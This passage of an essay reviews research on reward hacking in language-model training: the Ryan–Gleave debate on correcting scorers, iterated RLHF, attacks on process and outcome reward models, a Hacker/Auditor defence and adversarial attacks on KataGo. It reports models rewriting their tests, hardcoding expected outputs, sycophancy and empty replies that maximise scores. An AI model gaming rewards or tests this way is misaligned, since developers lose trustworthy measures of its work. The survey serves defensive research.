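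Part of Ryan's dilemma looks different in 2026, because a good deal of reinforcement learning now runs without the human correction his argument depends on. Developers train reasoning models heavily on automated checks of outcomes, as DeepSeek did for mathematics. In *Countdown-Code*, models learned to rewrite the test, and there was no human rater to mark the cheats down. The use of automated checks doesn't prove that human labels were too inefficient, because a program that checks answers is also more accurate than a person on many maths problems.

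### Wasteful or dangerous

Ryan also questioned whether a hacked reward model matters much for safety. He expected a scorer that fails to predict what raters would say to lead to a somewhat less useful product. This failure can happen without a clever policy, so it should show up early, and companies have commercial reasons to fix it.

Gleave worried more about the lasting effects of exploitation on the policy. He pictured training as a path through possible programs. If every step rewards good behaviour, the policy may become more capable while staying aligned. But if one step rewards bad behaviour, training has started to build a component that works against the developers. Once they notice and correct the scorer, further training might remove that component or make it better at getting past the new scorer. To avoid this, the scorer only has to be reliable in the region that the policy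 is likely to explore, but Gleave thought that existing reward models weren't reliable even there.

When the two discussed this again under the July 2023 post, Ryan said that pushing a policy towards one exploit and then another shouldn't much affect its general behaviour. By then Gleave accepted most of the sample-efficiency argument for the ordinary case, where developers retrain a reward model on human judgements of the policy's recent outputs. At worst, he wrote, the policy would bounce from one exploit to the next, which would be "useless, but probably not that dangerous". He still thought lasting damage was possible but said his view didn't depend on it.

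That large concession leaves labels as the main issue in the ordinary case, and he didn't change his position on them. He thought sample efficiency might already be poor, since he wouldn't have called any model of the time aligned, and he suspected that it varied a lot between tasks. Where human feedback works badly, companies will still want a product and may train on a less reliable score.

Ryan's position also has a limit. He mentioned in passing that he was assuming low stakes, meaning that no single output can do irreparable harm and that correction can safely come afterwards. If one bad action could be catastrophic, raters marking it down in the next batch would be too late to prevent the harm. For such cases Ryan would welcome a scorer that is always right, because developers could use it to block bad outputs before they take effect.

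### Raters who can be fooled

The exchange rests on a premise that both men accepted, which is that the raters themselves aren't fooled. Ryan said at the outset that the method requires people to be robust against the policy, and he treated this as a separate problem. Splitting the scorer error shows what he set aside. If R is the judgement that a careful rater would give, then

S − V = (S − R) + (R − V).

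New labels can reduce S − R, the scorer's error in predicting the rater, but not R − V, the rater's own error. Even a scorer that predicted raters perfectly would reproduce all of that second error. Raters misjudged the robot that only seemed to grasp its object, so more labels from the same camera angle would have trained the scorer more firmly toward the wrong answer.

For chat replies that a person can assess, R − V may be small enough for Ryan's argument to hold. But he extended the argument to debate and other forms of scalable oversight, and Gleave disagreed with him most on this point. When the work is too complex for people to judge, the person who is supposed to correct the scorer may be unable to do so.

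Gleave then offered what he thought was the best case for Ryan's side. Scalable oversight already has to handle a person who answers "I don't know" to many questions. Developers might train a model that copies human verdicts where people can judge, and answers "I don't know" everywhere else, including on exploits. The oversight method would then work on the inputs that got "I don't know". The model would only have to detect that an input is suspicious, which Gleave considered somewhat easier than judging it correctly. He added that detecting such inputs was still far from solved.

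### Sending the policy back to its checkpoint

Gleave also suggested a compromise during the first exchange. It would still train the policy directly on the scorer and have humans correct the scorer, but the policy would carry nothing over from a run that exploited the scorer.

1. Developers save a copy of the policy and train it on the current scorer.
2. People rate the trained policy's outputs, including any exploits it has found.
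3. Developers retrain the scorer on those ratings.
4. They throw away the trained policy, go back to the saved copy and train that on the corrected scorer.
5. They can do this once per checkpoint, or repeat it until people approve of the result, and then save a new checkpoint and move on.

The discarded policy serves to find exploits. In ordinary online correction, the policy that found an exploit keeps training, and later updates have to undo the parameter changes the exploit produced. Here, the surviving policy never receives reward for the exploits the discarded one found. It may still find a different exploit in the corrected scorer, so people repeat the cycle until they are satisfied. If an exploit fools the raters, they will approve the policy that uses it, and the scheme does not protect against it.

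The drawback is the discarded training. If each stretch between checkpoints takes three attempts on average, developers run three times as much reinforcement learning and collect three batches of ratings for each stretch they complete. Gleave expected the scheme to be much less efficient than the standard method, and proposed measuring the slowdown to estimate the "robustness tax", the performance that developers give up for safety against exploits.

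Ryan asked what safety benefit the scheme would have, since he thought sample efficiency was the only important thing at stake. His question is fair, because resetting the policy is only worthwhile if exploitation has effects that later correction fails to remove. Resetting also can't settle the larger argument, since Gleave said he would still worry about the scorer's robustness if developers restarted the policy every time they updated the scorer.

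### Four rounds with a rater that can't be fooled

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated correction under conditions that favour it. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters, and its score also served as the true objective, so R − V was zero by construction. Labels required only computation. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the scorers it trained on had 70 or 160 million.

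In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions. The large model labelled the pairs, the team trained a fresh scorer on the labels, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). The team ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every configuration. They varied which rounds' labels the scorer learned from, whether the policy trained on the newest scorer or on a combination of old and new ones, and where the policy started each round.

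Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round as the scorers came closer to the large model's judgements. For most configurations, the gains in true score tailed off after the third round. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every configuration, even though the rater was right every time.

Keeping all the earlier labels and adding the new ones gave the best results by a wide margin. One plausible reason is that a scorer trained only on the latest replies has no examples of exploits the policy no longer uses, so an old exploit can start to score well again. But keeping all the labels means each scorer takes more compute to train than the last. Over four rounds, the scorers train on ten batches of labels in total, counting repeats, instead of four.

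The results on starting points bear on the checkpoint scheme. Resetting the policy to its original state every round was robust but limited its improvement. Policies that continued from the previous round, or from a blend of old and new parameters, often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. This supports Gleave's suspicion that exploitation leaves traces. It doesn't show that the traces amount to a component that works against the developers, since Wolf and colleagues also mention another possible explanation, that a policy trained for too long may produce such uniform replies that later rounds have little variety to select from.

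Blocking one exploit can also lead the policy to find another. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one worthless string by rule, the policy switched to a different one. A rule stops only the string it specifies, but a scorer trained on labelled examples may also give similar exploits lower scores, which may be why repeated correction made more lasting progress in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

The experiment is weaker evidence on whether correction can keep pace with exploitation. Its new labels arrived every 6,000 steps, while some exploits in Lyu and colleagues' runs took hold within 300. The two setups differ too much for a direct comparison, but developers who correct the scorer only between long runs leave plenty of time for exploits to develop. Because its rater was simulated, the experiment also can't show how much frequent correction would cost with human raters and a frontier model.

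### Correcting the scorer without new labels

Because human labels are slow and expensive, much recent work tries to update the scorer without them. Wang and colleagues describe one method that uses a language model to label the policy's latest outputs, and another that trains the policy and reward model against each other in alternating updates. They conclude that updating the policy and reward model together reduces the mismatch between a changing policy and a scorer trained on old data. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) goes further and improves the reward model at every training step, using groups of replies from the current policy and no human labels.

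These methods keep the tight loop but drop the person who, in Ryan's argument, made it safe by recognizing the exploit. A second model may reward the same exploit, and a scorer that learns from its own scores has no outside source of correction.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach with a method called R2M. An ordinary reward model reads only the text of a reply. R2M also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes that text. The team found that two replies tend to have less similar hidden states when people judged them differently, especially in the network's deeper layers, so these states seem to contain information about quality.

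At each training step, R2M works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of replies to each prompt, and the scorer rates them using both the text and the hidden states. Early in training the text counts for more, and the weight on the hidden states grows over time.
2. The policy trains on the scores, and R2M collects its updated hidden states.
3. R2M takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring reply in each group and treats them as a preferred and a rejected reply.
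4. It trains the scorer on these pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry method, plus a term that widens the differences between scores within a group.

Only the small part of the scorer that turns the hidden states into the final score changes. The large language model inside the scorer stays frozen, so this adds little computation, much less than retraining the whole scorer would.

The team compared R2M with the same reinforcement learning on a frozen scorer. They used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares replies, and a test of summarising Reddit posts. In the table, "self-labelled" means the scorer's final layer learned from the scorer's own scores without seeing the hidden states.

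| Share of comparisons won | Frozen scorer | Self-labelled | R2M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 26.0% | 27.0% | 31.2% |
| Dialogue, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 30.2% | 31.8% | 38.2% |
| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 75.3% | 66.9% | 81.6% |

Self-labelling helped slightly on dialogue and clearly hurt summaries, so most of R2M's advantage comes from the hidden states. Replacing them with random noise cut the LLaMA3 model's win rate to 26.4 per cent, below the result with a frozen scorer. With R2M, that model's replies were also about 8 per cent shorter than with the frozen scorer. Reward models often overrate length, so the shorter replies are evidence against one familiar exploit.

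Huang and colleagues conclude that R2M lets developers optimise harder without overoptimisation. The policy did move further from its starting point, earn higher scores and win more comparisons. But win rates at the end of training don't show whether score and true value had begun to diverge along the way, which is what Wolf and colleagues measured. The scorer's accuracy on a fixed set of human comparisons rose from 72.3 per cent to 77.4 with the Qwen policy and 78.6 with LLaMA3, but Lyu and colleagues found that this kind of accuracy predicts exploitation poorly.

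The third step is the weak point. In the three-answer model, if a group contained an exploit and an ordinary answer, R2M would get a pair with the exploit marked as preferred because of its score of 4. Unless the hidden states had already lowered that score, the update would teach the scorer to overrate the exploit further. A human rater who wasn't fooled would have preferred the ordinary answer.

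## The case for making the scorer robust beforehand

Correction can begin only after the policy has found an exploit and somebody has recognised it. The third view is that developers should focus on improving the scorer before training. Tight coupling does no harm where the scorer is right, because a policy that searches hard for high scores then finds good outputs. Developers can build larger reward models, train the scorer on attacks (adversarial training), average several scorers (an ensemble), or replace a learned judge with a program that checks the answer.

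A scorer made robust beforehand can be used to train many policies, and developers don't have to pause a run to label new replies. They also keep whatever advantage on-policy training has over its alternatives.

### Which errors do harm

A scorer can be robust without being exact, because overrating every reply by the same amount changes neither the ranking nor the advantages. The dangerous errors are those that rank a worse reply above a better one.

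Misjudging how far apart answers are in value is less serious than ranking them in the wrong order. Suppose three answers are worth 0, 1 and 2, and the scorer gives them 0, 1 and 4. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem, average true value changes with optimisation strength at a rate equal to its covariance with the score. Because the scores and true values put the answers in the same order, that covariance can't be negative, so harder optimisation never lowers average true value, whatever mix of answers the model starts with. A scorer that ranked every possible reply to every prompt correctly would be safe in this sense, but there are far too many possible replies for anyone to check the whole ranking.

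Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for a stronger guarantee, one that holds whatever path training takes. They compare whole policies by the average reward J that each collects. A score and a true objective are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_score(π) > J_score(π′).

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the score can never lower true value.

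Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the score counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable for a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't. Each extra point on the score means cleaning another of those two rooms, and the owner can lose at most the kitchen in exchange, which is worth the same. If the score counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values those two more.

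The first score is no longer unhackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to its owner, while one that always cleans just the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only in two uninteresting cases, when one function gives every policy the same value (it is *trivial*) or when both rank all policies identically (they are *equivalent*).

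The proof is easiest for policies that can toss a coin at the start and stick with the result. Suppose an unhackable pair is neither trivial nor equivalent, and take a policy B that is best under both functions and a policy W that is worst under both. Any third policy has the same true value as some lottery between B and W, say one that gives B a 60 per cent chance. It also has the same score as some lottery between them, say one that gives B a 40 per cent chance. A lottery that gives B a 50 per cent chance is then worth less than the third policy but scores higher, so the pair is hackable after all. The pair can avoid this only if the two percentages match for every policy, which makes the functions equivalent.

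Policies that choose afresh at every step need a different, geometric proof. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. Unless the two functions rise in the same direction, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. The theorem therefore covers any set of policies with room for small adjustments in every direction. It still applies if we keep only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that rarely act at random, because both sets have that room.

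A finite set of policies is an exception because there are gaps between them. One can change the true reward function gradually until two policies that it ranked differently become tied, and stop before any pair swaps places. This gives a useful proxy that never reverses a ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. The exception doesn't easily apply to language models, because they give every possible next word some probability and training can adjust those probabilities by tiny amounts.

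The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because a scorer can be hackable and still lead to the best answer every time when fully optimised. The scorer that gives 0, 1 and 4 is an example. A policy that gives the best answer 30 per cent of the time and the worst otherwise scores 1.2, while one that always gives the middle answer scores 1, yet the first policy is worth only 0.6. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict. It also counts valuable behaviour that scores badly, even if training is unlikely to come across it, such as an agent solving climate change while it learns to wash dishes. They still conclude that learned scorers are almost certainly hackable, and recommend that developers validate any policy trained on one before they deploy it.

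*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less demanding test. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, the score must correlate with true value on a reference policy's behaviour, and it counts as hackable if the policy that maximises it is worse than that reference. With the starting model as the reference, the 0, 1, 4 scorer passes. The scorer in the earlier three-answer model fails because full optimisation leaves only exploits, and true value drops from 1.10 to 0.

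### How well current scorers resist pressure

*Process reward models* rate every step of a written solution, so they should detect when a correct answer was reached through bad reasoning. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three process reward models for mathematics under three levels of pressure. Two were from Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and one was from Qwen, with 7 billion.

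In the lightest test, which involved no optimisation, the team edited existing solutions and recorded how the scores of the two larger models changed. Style should not affect the score, and rewording, padding or trimming a solution lowered it by at most 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But neither model reliably penalised broken logic. A false assumption in the reasoning lowered the average score by 0.78 with Qwen but only 0.15 with Skywork. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question lowered it by 0.32 with Qwen and 0.20 with Skywork. (Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork is the better of the two at detecting the wrong question, though its scores fell less on average.)

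For the second test, the team searched for strings of text that raise the score of a flawed solution. The best string for the small Skywork model raised the average score of eight flawed solutions not used in the search from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's score never rose by more than 0.07, and Qwen's fell slightly under the longer strings. These results give some support for building larger scorers, although the test used only eight solutions.

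The third test used ordinary reinforcement learning. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with the scorer's rating as the only reward. Against the small Skywork model, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never passed 3 to 4 per cent. Against Qwen, the score reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had stopped doing mathematics and answered every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

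The scorer that had resisted the optimised strings failed completely in training. Qwen's model looks for mistakes, and the team used the score of the worst step as the score of the whole solution. A reply with no mathematics in it has no wrong step, so it could score highly. That score was right in the narrow sense that the reply contained no mathematical mistakes, but the developers cared about whether it solved the problem. Resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence that a scorer measures what its developers care about.

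The Skywork run failed in a less obvious way. When the team reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the solutions' average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy had scored 0.25, so about 43 per cent of the gain came from wording. The rest of the gain remained after the rewording, but it also brought few correct answers.

These runs tested the scorers under hard conditions. A policy this small solves hardly any AIME problems, so even a perfect scorer would have had few correct solutions to reward. Lyu and colleagues also saw exploits take hold only on hard problems. A program that compared the final answer with the known one would have given the empty reply no reward, and Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining such checks with ratings of the steps. But a program can check only what somebody has managed to specify. It also needs protection from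 tampering, since the models in *Countdown-Code* rewrote their own test.

Reward models that rate a whole reply have worse gaps. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked the model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that had access only to the scores, in a setup that took its text outside ordinary language. In one version of the attack, 97.6 per cent of the nonsense replies scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. In the other, all 800 did, averaging 43.8 against GPT-5's 17.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that 26.3-point lead means odds of more than 200 billion to one that a person would prefer the nonsense.

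Random text averaged −3.4, so the reward model doesn't overrate unfamiliar text in general, and the attacker had to search for text that it does overrate. The attacker was also less constrained than a chat policy usually is, because the team used no KL penalty and altered the attacker's text before scoring it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often normal training would end in gibberish, but it shows that a scorer can lead the rankings on ordinary replies and still be wildly wrong on other text.

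### Training the scorer against an attacker

Ensembles and adversarial training are the obvious repairs. An ensemble helps if its members make different mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared both repairs with a method of their own. It leaves the reward model unchanged and adds two networks:

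1. A language model called the Hacker trains to earn high scores from the reward model while avoiding detection.
2. A small classifier called the Auditor learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from replies that people preferred. It reads the reward model's internal activations, because the score alone can't separate the two groups.
3. As the Hacker changes its methods, the Auditor keeps learning. It also goes back over old exploits that it missed.
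4. The team freezes the Auditor and trains an ordinary policy on the score multiplied by A^γ, where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the reply is genuine and γ sets how severe the discount is.

The team identifies likely exploits without labeling them by hand. A Hacker reply counts as a likely exploit if it scores higher than the reply people preferred and its activations differ from the rejected reply's in a different way than the preferred reply's do.

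Among high-scoring replies, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ = 2, those values would cut the exploit in the three-answer model from a score of 4 to about 0.18, and a good answer only from 2 to 1.58. The ranking would then be correct. (The multiplication makes sense only for scores above zero, since shrinking a negative score raises it.)

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Code gaming means writing the expected outputs into the program or changing the tests.

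| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Passed held-out code tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Plain reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Plain reward model with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adversarially retrained reward model | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
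| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's replies | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Hacker and Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The ensemble did only a little better than a KL penalty, and it lowered helpfulness by 12 points compared with the plain reward model. The adversarial retraining in the fifth row looks for replies on which reward models disagree. Beigi and colleagues argue that this misses exploits such as sycophancy because the models share the biases of their training data, which is the blind spot Gleave worried about.

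The last two rows use exploits from the same Hacker, so the gap between them comes from how the team used those exploits. The Auditor may do better because it has better information. In one test, genuine replies and exploits had almost the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89, but the activations behind those scores differed clearly. Beigi and colleagues instead argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time repair, which the policy can eventually get around, whereas the Auditor works throughout training. This seems less likely to explain the gap, because the Auditor is also frozen during that training.

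Even with the method, code gaming remained nearly five times as common as before reinforcement learning. An Auditor trained on one exploit could also miss another. When the team trained it on sycophancy and tested it on excessive length, or the reverse, it ranked a genuine reply above an exploit about 76 per cent of the time. When code gaming was paired with either of those exploits, the figure was 55 to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The method also needs access to the reward model's activations and a second language model to train as the Hacker.

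Beigi and colleagues expect the frozen Auditor to withstand an ordinary policy because the Hacker attacked it harder than such a policy would. Researchers working on Go have studied for longer whether a defence that has beaten one attacker will also beat the next.

### What happened to the defences in Go

Go should be an easy game in which to build a robust system. The best programs are far stronger than any human, and the rules leave an attacker few legal moves. Resisting an opponent's tricks is also part of playing well, so making a program robust shouldn't make it weaker. The Go program KataGo chooses its moves by searching ahead with a neural network that rates positions, and an attacker can exploit mistakes in those ratings much as a policy exploits a scorer's errors.

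*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an attacking program with less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The program won more than 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, but lost to human amateurs. It won by attacking a large circular group of KataGo's stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting some practice games, initially 0.08 per cent, from positions with such groups. This worked against the original attacker. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, records that a network from May 2023 beat that attacker in 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games, even without searching ahead.

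Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against later networks. They measured KataGo's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits. One new attacker, again using circular groups, won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. More search reduced the attacker's win rate, to 27 per cent at 65,536 visits according to *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work. Another attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits with an unrelated trick that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones. The developer added both attacks to the training data in February 2024, but a further circular attack still won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

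The team also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. With some search, it usually learned to beat that attacker and all earlier ones. But the last attacker, trained with 26 per cent of the defender's computation, won 42 per cent of games against the final defender at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker that had never met the intermediate defenders used less than 5 per cent of the computation and won 81 per cent at 512 visits. It won 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds did give some protection. They required a lot of computation, mainly because finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

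The third defence changed the design of the network. KataGo's convolutional network analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and few of its practice games contained large circular groups. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Go has been un-solved* was more than 70 per cent confident that this combination explained the weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. A new attacker beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. They now suspect that the weakness comes from training a program only against itself, because neither side may ever build the positions that expose the mistake.

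Most of the successful attacks were variations on the circular group, as KataGo's developer also pointed out in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*. A person who understands one variation can defend against the others, but KataGo learned each from examples and then failed on the next. In Gleave's argument about labels, this is the expensive case, where corrections don't generalise.

A chat policy is a milder opponent than these attackers, but its scorer has a much harder task than judging a Go position and must handle far more possible inputs. The defences did make attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack. They think that training on a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. But the policy in a training loop keeps changing, so defending the scorer against earlier exploits addresses only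 part of the danger.

### The odds of success

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023), Gleave and his co-authors estimated when researchers would solve robustness. They gave a 20 per cent chance of a solution before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly), a 45 per cent chance of one afterwards, and a 35 per cent chance that robustness is never solved. These estimates are subjective and predate most of the work on defending KataGo.

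By "solved" they mean only that nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. A system that attackers could permanently trick into giving them 10 per cent more in a trade would still qualify. Even by this standard, they thought it more likely than not that transformative AI would come before the problem was solved. Their standard is far weaker than the one Skalse and colleagues ask for, and a scorer with many harmless exploits could meet it.

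They saw hope that somebody might have an unexpected insight, or that robustness might improve gradually as systems become more capable, as it has for image classifiers with pre-training. The larger Skywork model's resistance to optimised strings is consistent with gradual improvement, but KataGo's record is a reason not to rely on it.

Their main reason for doubt was that robustness tends to reduce accuracy. DensePure, a leading defence for image classifiers in 2022, came with mathematical guarantees against small changes to an image. It classified 84 per cent of unaltered images correctly, a level undefended models had reached four years earlier. If scorers face the same trade-off, a developer who wants a robust one will have to either accept less accurate scores for ordinary replies or build a more capable scorer than the task needs and give up some of its accuracy.

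## How much optimisation a given scorer can bear

Developers who can't make a scorer robust can still limit how much they optimise against it. In the three-answer model, true value peaked at h = 1.5 and then fell, so a developer who knew that number could have stopped there. In practice nobody sees true value during training, so developers would have to predict the peak from things they can measure, such as the size of the scorer, the number of comparisons it learned from and how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

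### The rise and fall in OpenAI's experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true score changes over the whole course of optimisation against a scorer. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the true objective. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller "proxy" scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised against a proxy and recorded the gold score as they went.

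They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the gains:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first and β sets how strongly the curve bends down, and each method has its own values. Setting the slope to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, and the whole gain is gone by twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone by about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

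Random noise in the scorer can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then the fraction of each extra point of score that is real equals

variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, half of each point gained in score is real improvement. Real progress is slower than the rise in score, but it never reverses. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the policy moving towards replies unlike those the scorer was trained on. A scorer trained on comparisons that longer answers won may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

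Larger scorers had a smaller β, and in reinforcement learning α hardly changed with size. The peak's position in reinforcement learning depends exponentially on α/β, so a small reduction in β can move it a long way. If α/β is 3, for example, the peak is at d = 7.4, and cutting β by a tenth moves it to 10.3.

Scorers of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data improved the gold score. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't help, but training once on four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

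A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL. This is mild evidence against the worry that stronger policies will exploit scorers sooner, but it rests on only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

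The reinforcement-learning formula also gives a rough estimate of how much it helps to correct the scorer during training. If developers split a total distance d into k equal stretches and train a fresh scorer for each, the final gain rises by βd log k, so each doubling of the number of scorers adds the same amount. This result assumes that α and β stay the same from one scorer to the next, and it can't hold for very large k. But it agrees with the diminishing returns that Wolf and colleagues later saw over four rounds.

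### Measuring the pressure from best-of-n

With best-of-n, developers can work out the distance without measuring it. Give each possible reply a position v between 0 and 1 according to its score, so that a random reply is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n replies then has density nv^(n−1), which piles up near 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this is 1.84 nats, and for n = 1,000 it is 5.91. Generating over 60 times as many replies thus increases d only from 1.36 to 2.43, so pushing a scorer very far this way takes a lot of computation.

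*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula gives an upper bound on the KL, which can be higher than the true value. For example, if a model always gives the same reply, choosing the best of 16 changes nothing, so the KL is zero, but the formula gives 1.84. The formula is accurate when repeated replies are very unlikely, as with long answers.

A safe KL budget for one method can't simply be carried over to another, because six nats of KL represent different amounts of optimisation in best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, whereas each reinforcement learning update builds on the last. Gao and colleagues found that KL in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to make it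 worse. Some of that movement may not affect the score, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. The two methods looked more alike when the team compared them at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a scorer learns from M comparisons and the policy may move K nats, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

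√min(log M, K).

The smaller of the two sets the limit. Once K exceeds log M, moving the policy further can't help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to determine where it should go.

The rule comes from a simplified model of choosing a reply. The model has a large stock of possible replies, whose true values are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Developers buy M comparisons between pairs of replies. A prompt then arrives, and a random fraction p of the stock is suitable for it. The policy uses the comparisons to pick a suitable reply, and it can move at most K nats from a base policy whose choices are independent of the values.

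The proof limits the gain in two separate ways:

1. *The KL budget.* Replies far above average are rare, and moving probability onto rare replies uses up KL. A standard inequality gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The best choice of t turns this into gain ≤ σ√(2K).
2. *The data.* M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the policy has learned nothing about the rest, so choosing among those gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared replies suit the prompt. Even a policy that knew their exact values could do no better than take the highest, and the highest of that many normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

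Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to this upper bound. If developers compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) replies, they learn the set's full ranking, and the policy can then pick the best reply from a random subset. For large budgets, this comes within a factor of about 1.4 of the bound.

Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from a thousand to a million doubles log M from 6.9 to 13.8 and multiplies the ceiling by about 1.4. Doubling the ceiling reached with a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. These figures assume that every labelled reply is relevant to every prompt. If only 1 per cent are, going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies the ceiling by about 1.8, because the first thousand provide so little relevant information.

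In this model, the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the square of the gain. That resembles Gleave's pessimistic case in the dispute with Ryan about labels, but the model assumes that developers choose all the pairs before they know anything about the values. Ryan's labels come from the improved policy's own replies, so each batch concentrates on the region that matters next. Aouad and colleagues leave that kind of collection for future work.

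A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The team increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n with each proxy on 128 new prompts, sampling 8,192 replies to each, and recorded the highest gold score reached at any n. A curve in √(log M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in these scores when the labels were clean, and about 95 to 96 per cent when noise had reversed a third of the labels.

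The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. With the smallest proxy and clean labels, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and log M explained 99.0 per cent. With noisy labels, log M did very slightly better. The larger proxies favoured √(log M) when the labels were clean. The fitted curves also had a free constant term, so they support the general shape of the rule more than the figure of 1.4, which comes from the theory.

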